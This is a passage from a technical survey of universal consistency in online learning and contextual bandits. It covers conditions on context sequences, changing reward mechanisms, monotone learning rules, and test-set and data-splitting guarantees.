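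Blanchard and colleagues combine the two approaches, which they describe as a trade-off between generalization and personalization. A shop could do the same by treating first-time visitors according to a general policy, based on what similar visitors bought, and learning the tastes of each regular customer individually. It is hard to choose the dividing point between the two because the right one depends on the sequence, which the learner does not know in advance.

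The combination works because the first M appearances of each context in a C2 sequence satisfy C1, for any fixed M. The list of policies therefore works on these rounds, and only contexts that appear more than M times need their own learners. The cap M must rise over time, but not so fast that the list handles too many repetitions.

The algorithm sorts the rounds by how often the current context has appeared so far. Category 0 contains the first three appearances, category 1 the 4th to the 15th, category 2 the 16th to the 63rd, and category p those from number 4^p up to just below 4^(p+1). It treats each category as a separate problem, in four steps:

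- **Periods.** For category p, it divides the time between one power of two and the next into 2^p equal periods. Within a period it sticks to one method, either the list or separate learners.
- **Testing.** When a context first appears in a period, at round t, the algorithm reserves it for testing the separate learners with probability 1/(2t^(1/4)), and for testing the list with the same probability. At a million rounds, this is about 1.6 percent each. All later appearances in the same category and period serve the same purpose, because a separate learner shows its worth only over a run of visits.
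- **Estimating.** It divides the rewards from the test rounds by the probability of testing, as EXP3 does, to estimate what each method would have earned over the whole period.
- **Choosing.** It uses separate learners in the following periods only if their estimated reward exceeds that of the best policy on the list by more than a penalty. The penalty is smaller for higher categories.

Periods matter because the nature of the contexts may change over time. An average over the whole past could hide that a method has recently begun to fail.

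The proof splits the categories at some level p_0. A separate learner with K actions loses at most 2√(K ln K / N) per visit on average over N visits, and every context in category p has appeared at least 4^p times, so the average loss in category p is at most a constant times 2^(−p/4), up to terms that vanish with time. These bounds have a finite sum over p, so for any tolerance, p_0 can be chosen so that the combined average loss in all categories above it stays within that tolerance. This holds for every sequence of contexts, even one that violates C2.

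The argument uses C2 for the finitely many categories below p_0. Their rounds satisfy C1, so some policy on the list is nearly as good as the best policy for those rounds. Once the list includes that policy, the comparison favours the list in each of these categories, because the penalty is larger than the remaining estimation error. The loss in these categories then shrinks to nearly zero. The tolerance was arbitrary, so the total average loss goes to zero.

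In practice, the constants make the rule much cruder than this description suggests. The algorithm uses separate learners for category p until the comparison begins at round 2^(32p), which is about round 4.3 billion for category 1. With two actions, the penalty per round is 11.8/2^(p/4), which exceeds the maximum reward of 1 for every context seen fewer than about a billion times. In any shorter run, the algorithm in effect uses the list for the first three appearances of each context and a separate learner for the rest. The adaptive cap matters for the limit, which is all the theorem covers.

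### Why partial feedback costs nothing with finitely many actions

With finitely many actions, the learnable sequences are the same as in noiseless classification with full feedback. To see why in the noiseless case, suppose the best action is the same throughout each set of some partition. With full feedback, a learner finds the best action in a set after one visit. With partial feedback and K actions, it needs at most K visits. Under C2, the share of rounds that are first visits tends to zero, so K times that share does too. With infinitely many actions, there is no such bound, and the number of visits needed can grow from one set to the next as fast as the sequence allows.

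Noise increases the number of visits needed, but the number stays finite. By the EXP3 bound, reaching an average loss of 0.1 with ten actions takes at most about 9,200 visits to a context. Memorising is no longer enough, because each visit reveals only a noisy reward for one action. It would be enough in the noiseless problem with full feedback, for which Blanchard and colleagues point out a new optimistically universal rule that uses a list of functions for new inputs and recalls the stored label for repeated ones.

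Partial feedback therefore only slows learning. For classification with a function class, *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* (2024) proves a bound on the slowdown when a learner predicts one of k labels and is told only whether the prediction was right. This partial feedback multiplies the best achievable number of mistakes by at most 6k.

The proof turns a learner that makes at most r mistakes with full feedback into one for partial feedback. After a wrong prediction, the new learner doesn't see which of the k possible labels was correct, so it makes k copies of the original learner and gives each a different guess. One of the copies has always received correct information. After r mistakes, there are at most k^r copies, and a method for combining the advice of many experts, one of whom errs at most r times, makes on the order of kr mistakes in total. Some dependence on k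 is unavoidable. With only one input, full feedback reveals the label after one mistake, while a learner that guesses in random order under partial feedback makes (k − 1)/2 mistakes on average.

This bound becomes useless when the number of labels is infinite. A learner with partial feedback then cannot guarantee a single finite mistake bound for all sequences, even if it knows the class. Hanneke, Shaeiri and Wang (2025), in *For Universal Multiclass Online Learning, Bandit Feedback and Full Supervision are Equivalent*, show that the two kinds of feedback are equivalent if the bound may depend on the sequence. For a given class, a learner that makes only finitely many mistakes on every realizable sequence exists under partial feedback exactly when one exists under full feedback. Such learners exist exactly when the class has no infinite multiclass Littlestone tree.

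For example, suppose there is a single input whose label is some natural number. A learner that tries 0, 1, 2, … finds the label after finitely many mistakes, although no limit on the number of mistakes holds for all labels. This doesn't contradict the result that infinitely many actions require C1 instead of C2, because that result is for a setting with no function class, where each new context can have its own hidden action, unrelated to the others. The learner may need only finitely many tries to find each action and still be too late every time, as in the doubling sequence, where the context changes before the search is likely to succeed.

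## What changes when rewards may vary over time?

Rewards can change with the season. Sunscreen sells well in June and hardly at all in December, whatever the shop recommends. Rewards can also depend on the learner's past actions. A customer who sees the same recommendation every day may stop buying, and a rival may cut the price of whatever the shop promotes.

The simple bandit rule from the previous section fails when rewards drift. Suppose action A always pays 0.5, while action B pays 1 for the first million rounds and 0 afterwards. The rule explores less and less often, so its file for B fills up slowly, and the average in that file stays above 0.5 until about round 2.8 million. By then the rule has earned about 1 million, while always choosing A would have earned 1.4 million, or about 0.15 more per round. If B recovers and collapses again over longer and longer periods, the gap keeps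 returning to 0.15.

EXP3 does not have this problem, because its guarantee holds for any sequence of rewards. So the two methods that run on EXP3, the list of policies and the separate learners for each context, still work where they worked before. The difficulty is choosing between them.

### Five kinds of reward mechanism

Blanchard and colleagues classify reward mechanisms by what the reward distribution in round t may depend on, besides the chosen action:

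- **Stationary:** the current context only. This is the fixed mechanism of the previous section.
- **Memoryless:** also the round number, as with seasonal demand.
- **Oblivious:** also all earlier contexts, but not the learner's actions.
- **Online:** also the learner's earlier actions and the rewards they brought, as with the rival shop.
- **Prescient:** the whole sequence of contexts, including future ones, but not the learner's actions.

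Each of the first four kinds of rewards includes the one before it, so a context sequence learnable with online rewards is also learnable with the other three. Prescient rewards also include oblivious ones but are not part of this chain.

Consistency still means doing at least as well, in the long run, as every fixed measurable policy. This can be a modest goal when rewards change. If action A pays 1 on even days and action B pays 1 on odd days, every policy that ignores the date averages 1/2, and the learner is allowed to do the same. No learner could match a benchmark that switches actions freely, since a daily coin flip could decide which action pays.

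Under online rewards, the comparison also evaluates a policy in each round by the reward its action would have earned after the learner's own past actions. A policy that never pesters customers therefore gets no credit for the goodwill it would have built if followed from the start.

### No single rule for every learnable sequence

With full feedback, and in bandits with fixed rewards, one rule succeeds on every learnable sequence. Such a rule is called optimistically universal. Blanchard and colleagues prove that none exists for bandits with finitely many actions (at least two) when rewards can change over time, even if the rewards must be memoryless. The theorem applies to every context space that has a distribution giving each single point probability zero, such as [0, 1].

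The proof uses two groups of sequences, each learnable even with online rewards, and shows that no single rule works for both. The first group contains the sequences that satisfy C1, where the list of policies works. The second contains the sequences that are fixed in advance and satisfy C2. These visit so few different points that a separate EXP3 learner for each point works.

In one example, contexts in [0, 1] alternate between idle and active stretches. In an idle stretch, the context never changes and no action gives any reward. An active stretch that begins at round T goes through T/8 new, randomly drawn points eight times in the same order. The idle stretches grow so long that earlier rounds hardly affect the average. Each randomly drawn point appears only eight times, so the sequence behaves much like independent draws and satisfies C1.

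One action is safe and always pays 0.75 in active stretches. The other is risky. At each point a coin flip decides whether it pays 0 or 1, and the result holds for all eight passes. The next active stretch uses new coins. (The adversary can arrange this in advance by cutting [0, 1] into intervals so short that two drawn points almost never share one.)

If the learner tries the risky action at every point in the first pass, it earns 0.5 per round instead of 0.75. After that it knows the better action at each point and earns 0.875. By the end of the stretch's eight passes, it has collected 6.625 per point, compared with 6 for the safe action. At the end of the first pass, however, its average over all rounds so far is about 0.028 below that of the always-safe policy. This shortfall recurs in every active stretch, but consistency requires it to vanish.

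The learner must therefore explore less and less in the first pass. It then has almost no gains to offset exploration in the second pass, so it must explore little there too, and the same holds for each later pass. In the proof, the bound on exploration grows by a factor of four with each pass. Over eight passes the total factor is 65,536, but the bound stays small if exploration in the first pass is rare enough.

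The adversary waits for an active stretch in which the learner hardly tries the risky action. It then uses the points and coins that occurred as the start of a new, fixed sequence. It repeats the procedure with 16 passes, then 32, and so on. The resulting sequence satisfies C2 because new points become increasingly rare.

On this sequence, a fixed measurable policy takes the better action at each visited point. It earns about 0.875 in those stretches, while the learner earns about 0.75. In the proof, the learner's average falls short of the policy's by at least 1/32 infinitely often. A separate learner for each point would have succeeded, because the points come back more and more often.

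### Why the learner cannot find out in time

While active stretches have eight passes, the learner cannot rule out that they always will, and if they do, regular exploration makes it inconsistent. It can respond when the number of passes doubles, but then the same reasoning applies to 16 passes. The adversary doubles the number again only after the learner has stopped exploring.

Full feedback removes the dilemma because a learner that plays safe still sees the reward the risky action would have given. Fixed rewards remove it too, because the coins can't change between stretches, so a method's past performance is a guide to its future performance. The optimistically universal rule for fixed rewards tests both methods and adopts the better one, but an adversary can change the rewards after the test.

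A learner that tolerates a small permanent loss can avoid the problem. In the example, exploring every new point loses at most about 0.01 per round once there are 25 passes, so the learner can play safe below 25 passes and explore from then on. Blanchard and colleagues prove in general that for every ε > 0, one rule comes within ε of every fixed policy on all C2 sequences, even with adversarial rewards. Lowering ε over time would remove the remaining loss, but how fast the learner can safely lower it depends on the sequence.

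### Some C2 sequences are not learnable at all

So far, each sequence had some rule that worked on it. When rewards can change over time, there are also C2 sequences on which every rule fails, even a rule designed for that sequence.

Blanchard and colleagues construct such a sequence by dividing the context space into infinitely many regions. Region 1 supplies the points in every second active stretch, region 2 in every fourth, region 3 in every eighth, and so on. The sequence repeats each point from region i k times, where k is the largest power of two that is at most i. It satisfies C2 because the points from each low-numbered region behave like independent draws and the high-numbered regions contribute few distinct points.

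Each region keeps its number of passes forever, so a learner that is consistent for memoryless rewards must eventually stop exploring there. When it does, the adversary permanently fixes the coins in that region and moves to a region with a higher number. This happens in one region after another, so the learner's average shortfall is at least 1/128 infinitely often.

In this proof, the learner fails on rewards that never change, because it has to guard against possible changes. A rule designed for fixed rewards would do well on the same rewards.

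### Conditions between C1 and C2

A sequence satisfies C2 if it satisfies C1 after we delete every repeated context. When rewards change over time, universal consistency depends on how many of the repeats we can put back, and how fast. To measure this at scale i, we divide the time from each power of two to the next into 2^i equal periods and keep only the first appearance of each context in each period. A larger i keeps more repeats.

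Condition C5 requires a schedule T_0 < T_1 < T_2 < … such that the sequence satisfies C1 if we keep contexts at scale 0 from round T_0, at scale 1 from round T_1, and so on. Every C1 sequence satisfies C5, since deleting contexts cannot increase the number of visits to remote sets. Every fixed C2 sequence also satisfies C5. In the doubling sequence of the previous section, for example, we can use scale i from round 4^i onwards. This keeps 2,046 of the first 1,048,575 rounds, and the share kept goes to zero as the number of rounds grows.

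C5 is sufficient for all five kinds of rewards. A learner that knows the schedule can use the list of policies for the contexts that the schedule keeps, and separate learners for the other repeats. But the learner has to be given the schedule, because a rule that could always find one from the data would be optimistically universal for online rewards, which is impossible.

For online rewards, C5 is also necessary. The adversary in the proof watches how often the learner tries the risky action, and lets rewards appear on more repeats when the learner explores little and on fewer when it explores a lot. The learner's exploration thus determines a schedule, and when C5 fails, every schedule fails on some sets of contexts. In those sets, the adversary can hide rewards that the learner explores too little to find.

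An oblivious adversary cannot observe the learner's actions, so Blanchard and colleagues can prove only weaker necessary conditions. One of them, C4, requires that as sets shrink to the empty set, the long-run share of kept contexts in them goes to zero uniformly over all scales. The sequence with infinitely many regions violates C4 because every region repeatedly fills half of the rounds so far.

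C6 adds a limit on short-run concentration. If a set has a small enough long-run share, then its share between rounds τ and 2τ must also be small for late τ. The same threshold must work for all scales. The round τ may depend on the contexts seen so far.

One sequence on [0, 1] satisfies C4 but not C6. In some stretches, it repeats each point 1,024 times and draws its points from a comb, a set of narrow intervals that together cover about 0.1 percent of [0, 1]. Later stretches of this type use ever finer combs. Other types repeat points more or less often, and their combs cover correspondingly less or more of [0, 1]. In the long run, the share of points that fall in any fixed set is no larger than the set's length, as C4 requires. But all the points in a stretch lie in that stretch's own small comb, which violates C6, so the sequence is not learnable with oblivious rewards.

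For two or more actions (finitely many) and contexts in a space like [0, 1], the results are:

| Rewards | Necessary | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | C2 | C2 |
| Memoryless | C2, which is not enough | C5 |
| Oblivious | C6 | C5 |
| Prescient | C7 | C5 |
| Online | C5 | C5 |

C7 is a stricter version of C6 in which the adversary need not recognise the right moment from past contexts alone. Whether C7 and C5 are the same is an open question. If they are, C5 is also the exact condition for prescient rewards. Blanchard and colleagues believe C5 is strictly stronger than C6 in general. They leave the exact conditions for memoryless and oblivious rewards open.

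Independent draws and stationary sequences satisfy C1, so they are learnable under all of these models, though changing rewards require a different algorithm.

### Where changing rewards make no difference

If the context space is countable, every C2 sequence visits few distinct points relative to its length. Running a separate EXP3 learner for each point then succeeds on all of these sequences, even with online rewards, so this rule is optimistically universal.

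With a countably infinite set of actions, the condition is C1, as it is for fixed rewards. The rule based on the list of policies is then optimistically universal, although no such rule exists for two actions. The difference arises because the sequences that call for separate learners are not learnable with infinitely many actions.

Universal consistency remains impossible for uncountable action sets without continuity, and unbounded rewards still require C3. If rewards are uniformly continuous in the action and the action set is totally bounded, like [0, 1], the same results hold as for finitely many actions, including the impossibility result.

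### Later work

The gap for memoryless and oblivious rewards still appears to be open as of late 2026. Later work has studied related questions with full feedback and a restricted comparison class.

Hanneke and Wang (2025), in *A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes*, determine which classes of binary classifiers have an optimistically universal rule. Thresholds on the line have none, although every input sequence is learnable. A learner that knows the first million inputs in advance needs to consider at most 1,000,001 labellings. If it predicts with the majority of those still possible, each mistake rules out at least half of them, so it makes at most 19 mistakes. But for any rule that doesn't know the sequence in advance, some sequence that proceeds like a binary search makes it err about half the time.

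The class of all measurable functions is larger but does have such a rule. Fewer sequences are learnable for this class, so a single rule has fewer to cover. Hanneke and Wang also show that their answers stay the same when labels are noisy or adversarial. *Universal Multiclass Transductive Online Learning* (2026) tentatively proposes one of their conditions for its own setting, which has more than two labels.

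*Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (Blanchard and Kpotufe, 2025) studies an adversary who picks each input's distribution from a restricted family. For linear classifiers, the learnable families are the same whether or not the adversary reacts to the learner, and one algorithm works for all of them without knowing which family the adversary uses. It is not known in general whether such an algorithm exists for other classes. For some classes of VC dimension 1, learning is strictly harder when the adversary reacts. The paper leaves contextual bandits to future work.

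## What does the guarantee tell someone with a finite sample?

On its own, universal consistency puts no constraint on what a rule does with any data set that exists. A rule that predicts 0 for every input until it has a billion examples, and then switches to a nearest-neighbour vote with k = √n, is universally consistent, because a limit does not depend on the first billion terms of a sequence. A nearest-neighbour vote that starts predicting 0 for everything once it has more than 10^30 examples is inconsistent, but no one will ever have enough data to notice. Sterkenburg quotes a similar verdict from the 2014 textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David. It is easy to make any algorithm consistent, so consistency alone may be a poor reason to prefer one algorithm to another.

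The usual reply is that nobody uses rules with such a switch. Practical methods follow the same recipe at every sample size, and whatever makes one of them inconsistent usually affects its results on small samples too. AdaBoost with decision stumps misclassifies about half of the checkerboard whether it has a thousand examples or a billion. A proof of consistency rules out permanent defects of this kind, but it does not limit how long a temporary defect lasts. By the slow-rate theorem, no proof could set a limit that holds for every distribution.

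### A rule that only memorises

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a second example without an artificial switch. Their rule stores the training data and predicts the majority label for any input it has seen and 0 for any other. If the inputs come from a countable set, this rule is universally consistent, because finitely many inputs carry nearly all the probability, and these appear repeatedly as the sample grows.

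The rule never uses what it has seen at one input to predict the label of another. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David doubt that it should be called a learner, and write that its consistency "raises doubt about the usefulness of consistency guarantees".

The objection is weaker for continuous inputs. If X is uniform on [0, 1], no input ever repeats, so the memorising rule always predicts 0 and is inconsistent. But a computer that stores ten measurements as 32-bit numbers can represent at most 2^320 different inputs, or about 2 × 10^96, and memorising is universally consistent on that finite set. If the distribution were spread evenly over the set, though, memorising would need far more examples than anyone could collect. A nearest-neighbour vote does far better on most real problems because η tends to vary gradually, but the theorem for countable sets doesn't reflect this advantage.

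Sterkenburg leaves open whether consistency can still count as a minimal justification, a "sanity check" that a method should pass, and instead argues for structural risk minimization from guarantees at a given sample size. Suppose there are 100 nested classes, with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. At 95 percent confidence, minimising the training error over the largest class gives an error bound proportional to √(100 + log 20). If the 25th class already contains the best classifier, the bound for structural risk minimization is 56 percent as large. If only the 100th class contains it, the bound is 2 percent larger. The user can usually tell which case applies from the training error and the class of the chosen classifier. Sterkenburg concludes that trading some fit for simplicity is sound even for a user who does not believe that the truth is simple. The bounds still hold only relative to the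 classes that the user picked.

### When another example makes the rule worse

Even a sensible consistent rule can get worse with more data. Devroye and colleagues call a rule smart if its expected error never rises with the sample size, whatever the distribution. A majority vote over all labels, which ignores the inputs, and a histogram rule whose cubes never change are both smart, but neither is universally consistent.

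The single-nearest-neighbour rule is not smart. With probability p, let the input be exactly 0 with label 1. Otherwise let it be uniform on [−1000, 1000] with label 0. A rule with one example gives every new input that example's label, so it errs when the two labels differ, which has probability 2p(1 − p). With two examples the error is

2p(1 − p) × [1/2 + 5(1 − p)/8],

which is larger whenever p is below 1/5. For p = 0.1 the error rises from 0.18 to about 0.191.

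The increase comes from the new inputs with label 0. With one example, the rule mislabels them only if that example is the point 0, which has probability 0.1. With two examples, exactly one is the point 0 with probability 0.18, and that point is then the nearest neighbour of five eighths of the interval on average. Both are the point 0 with probability 0.01, and then the rule mislabels all of these inputs. Their error therefore rises from 0.1 to about 0.12. The error at the point 0 falls from 0.9 to 0.81, but only a tenth of new inputs are there.

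A consistent rule has to keep changing as the sample grows, for instance by shrinking its cubes, and each change could raise the error. In 1996 Devroye and colleagues conjectured that no universally consistent rule is "smart", meaning that its expected error never rises with sample size, whatever the distribution.

Pestov (2021), in *A universally consistent learning rule with a universally monotone error*, disproved the conjecture, starting from an analysis of how splitting a cell can increase the error. Suppose 10 percent of the labels in a cell are 1, all in its left half. A vote among three examples from the whole cell errs with probability about 0.122. If the rule splits the cell and each half gets three examples, the right half has no errors, but the left half, where 20 percent of labels are 1, has an error of 0.262. The average is 0.131, so the error has risen even though the rule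 has twice as much data. Before the split, examples from the right half helped to outvote the 1s. With a very uneven split, the error can rise no matter how many examples each piece gets.

This happens only when nearly all the labels in a cell agree. Pestov's rule therefore splits a cell only if separate test examples show that its share of 1s lies between ε and 1 − ε, where ε shrinks towards zero over successive rounds. Each round uses one block of data to test the cells and another to label them. Both blocks are so large that the possible harm from a mistaken split cannot outweigh the gain from the extra votes. Between rounds, the rule ignores new examples and its error stays constant. Cells with only one label may never split, but they don't need to. Every other cell eventually splits, which makes the rule universally consistent.

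Pestov concedes that the rule is too slow for practical use and leaves open the search for a "natural" one. *Monotone Learning* (Bousquet, Daniely and colleagues, 2022) gives a more general method that turns any classification algorithm with finitely many labels into a monotone one, whose expected error never rises as the sample grows. With m examples, the new algorithm's expected error is at most that of the original at some sample size between about m/30 and m, plus a term of order √(log m / m). Applying the method to a nearest-neighbour vote with a suitable k gives another rule that is both consistent and monotone.

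*Making Learners (More) Monotone* (2019) proposed wrappers that keep an algorithm's old classifier until held-out data favour a new one. One of them is monotone with high probability, but the expected error can still rise. If the old classifier has error 0.20 and the new one 0.30, a 1 percent chance of switching by mistake raises the expected error to 0.201.

Bousquet, Daniely and colleagues allow for such mistakes by deliberately adding noise. If the algorithm flips 4 percent of its predictions at the smaller sample size, the old classifier's error is 0.224. At the larger size it flips only 2 percent, and the expected error, including the risk of a mistaken switch, is about 0.213. Noise increases a classifier's error only if that error is below 1/2, so the algorithm first uses data to choose between each classifier and its opposite.

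Like consistency, monotone error does not guarantee that a rule is any good. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022) lists memorising among the few provably monotone methods, although it is not a PAC learner. (The memorising rule must guess at random on unseen inputs. If it always predicts 0 there, its error can rise when it sees a noisy label for the first time.)

The problem depends heavily on the method. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) measured how error changes with the amount of training data for 28 methods on up to 265 data sets. About 14 percent of the curves were significantly ill-behaved, meaning that the error rose somewhere or the curve was not convex. The figure was 3.8 percent for nearest neighbours, 15.8 percent for support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel, and 45.7 percent for quadratic discriminant analysis, a parametric method.

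### What a test set certifies

Someone with a finished classifier can find out its error, whatever method produced it. Set aside m examples that played no part in training and count the mistakes. By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed error rate differs from the true error L_n by more than ε with probability at most

2 exp(−2mε²).

With 10,000 test examples, a classifier's test error rate is within about 0.014 of its true error rate at 95 percent confidence. The margin is about 0.043 with 1,000 examples and about 0.0043 with 100,000. These margins hold for every distribution and any number of measurements per input, but they can be much too wide for very good classifiers. If a classifier makes no mistakes on 10,000 examples, its true error rate is below about 0.0003 at the same confidence.

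The test examples must be fresh and come from the distribution in which the classifier will be used. A user who compares 1,000 classifiers on the same 10,000 examples has to multiply the bound by 1,000, which widens the margin to 0.023. The 95 percent applies to the procedure before anyone draws the test set. Sterkenburg notes that a conclusion about a particular classifier needs a further argument, such as that either its error is close to the observed rate or something exceptional has happened.

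### Why the distance to the Bayes risk stays unknown

A test set shows how often a classifier errs, but the user would need to know L* to tell how many of those errors a better classifier would have avoided. Devroye and colleagues prove that for every sample size n, every method of estimating L* and every ε > 0, some distribution makes the expected gap between the estimate and L* at least 1/4 − ε.

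The proof again uses coin-flip labels on a huge number of equally likely inputs. If no input repeats in the sample, labels flipped once per input and then fixed (L* = 0) look the same as labels flipped anew for each example (L* = 1/2). Any estimate e of L* is off by |e| in the first case and |e − 1/2| in the second. These errors sum to at least 1/2, so their average is at least 1/4, apart from the small chance of a repeat.

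A finite sample can bound L* from above. If a classifier errs on 20 percent of 10,000 test examples, its true error is, with high confidence, at most about 0.214, and L* cannot be higher than its true error. But unless some inputs repeat, the data cannot rule out that L* is zero.

Devroye and colleagues explain why a designer would want to know L*. If it were high, the designer would look for better measurements, and comparing it with L_n would show how much room for improvement is left. The test error of a strongly consistent rule converges to L* as the training and test sets both grow, but the convergence can be arbitrarily slow.

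A flat learning curve also doesn't show that the error is as low as it can get. In the earlier example of 1,000 stripes, someone who stopped the nearest-neighbour vote at 10,000 examples would see a flat curve near 0.5 and might conclude that the labels are pure noise. Yan and colleagues found sudden drops in error on real data sets too.

### Combining a parametric model with a consistent rule

A parametric model learns quickly if its assumptions are right and stops improving if they are wrong. A consistent rule keeps improving in the long run but may be slow. Data splitting gives the user most of the benefit of both. The user can train a linear classifier and a nearest-neighbour vote on one part of the data, then keep whichever makes fewer errors on the other part.

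The price of this choice is small. Suppose the true errors of the two classifiers differ by Δ, and the held-out part has m examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, the worse classifier wins with probability at most exp(−mΔ²/2), and the expected loss from choosing it is at most

Δ exp(−mΔ²/2) ≤ 0.61/√m.

A wrong choice is unlikely when the gap is large and adds little loss when the gap is small. With m = 10,000, the expected loss is at most about 0.006 for any distribution.

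Suppose the linear model is right and its error is 0.002 above L*, while the nearest-neighbour vote's is 0.03 above. Because the gap is only 0.028, choosing between them on held-out examples adds at most about 0.0006 to the expected error. Holding out examples also leaves the linear model fewer to train on, which matters little if they are a tenth of the data. Now suppose the linear model is wrong and can never get closer than 0.05 to L*. It is chosen as long as the nearest-neighbour vote is worse than that, and the vote is chosen once it is clearly better.

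The combined rule is universally consistent if both parts of the data grow without limit. The held-out part must grow too, because with a fixed size m the chance of a wrong choice never disappears. The held-out data also give a bound on the chosen rule's error. With two candidates and m = 10,000, the margin at 95 percent confidence is 0.015, compared with 0.014 for a single candidate. The same method, with more candidates, can choose a cube size to suit an unknown smoothness.

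### Minimal requirement or no guide at all

On one view, a general-purpose method should at least be universally consistent. Devroye and colleagues write that this property makes nonparametric methods "so attractive". If data keep arriving from a source that nobody understands, it seems unreasonable to choose a method whose error may stay above L* forever.

The opposing view, which is close to Sterkenburg's, is that consistency is too weak to guide the choice of method, and only guarantees at the available sample size deserve much weight. An inconsistent method such as a greedy tree may be the better choice at that size, and held-out data can show whether it is.

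Data splitting makes this dispute less important than it looks. Adding a nearest-neighbour vote to the list of candidates gives consistency, for an expected loss of at most 0.006 with 10,000 held-out examples. Because consistency is so easy to add, it is little help in choosing which method to use today. But a test set can reveal avoidable error only if some candidate avoids it, and only a universally consistent rule is certain to do so with enough data, whatever the distribution.
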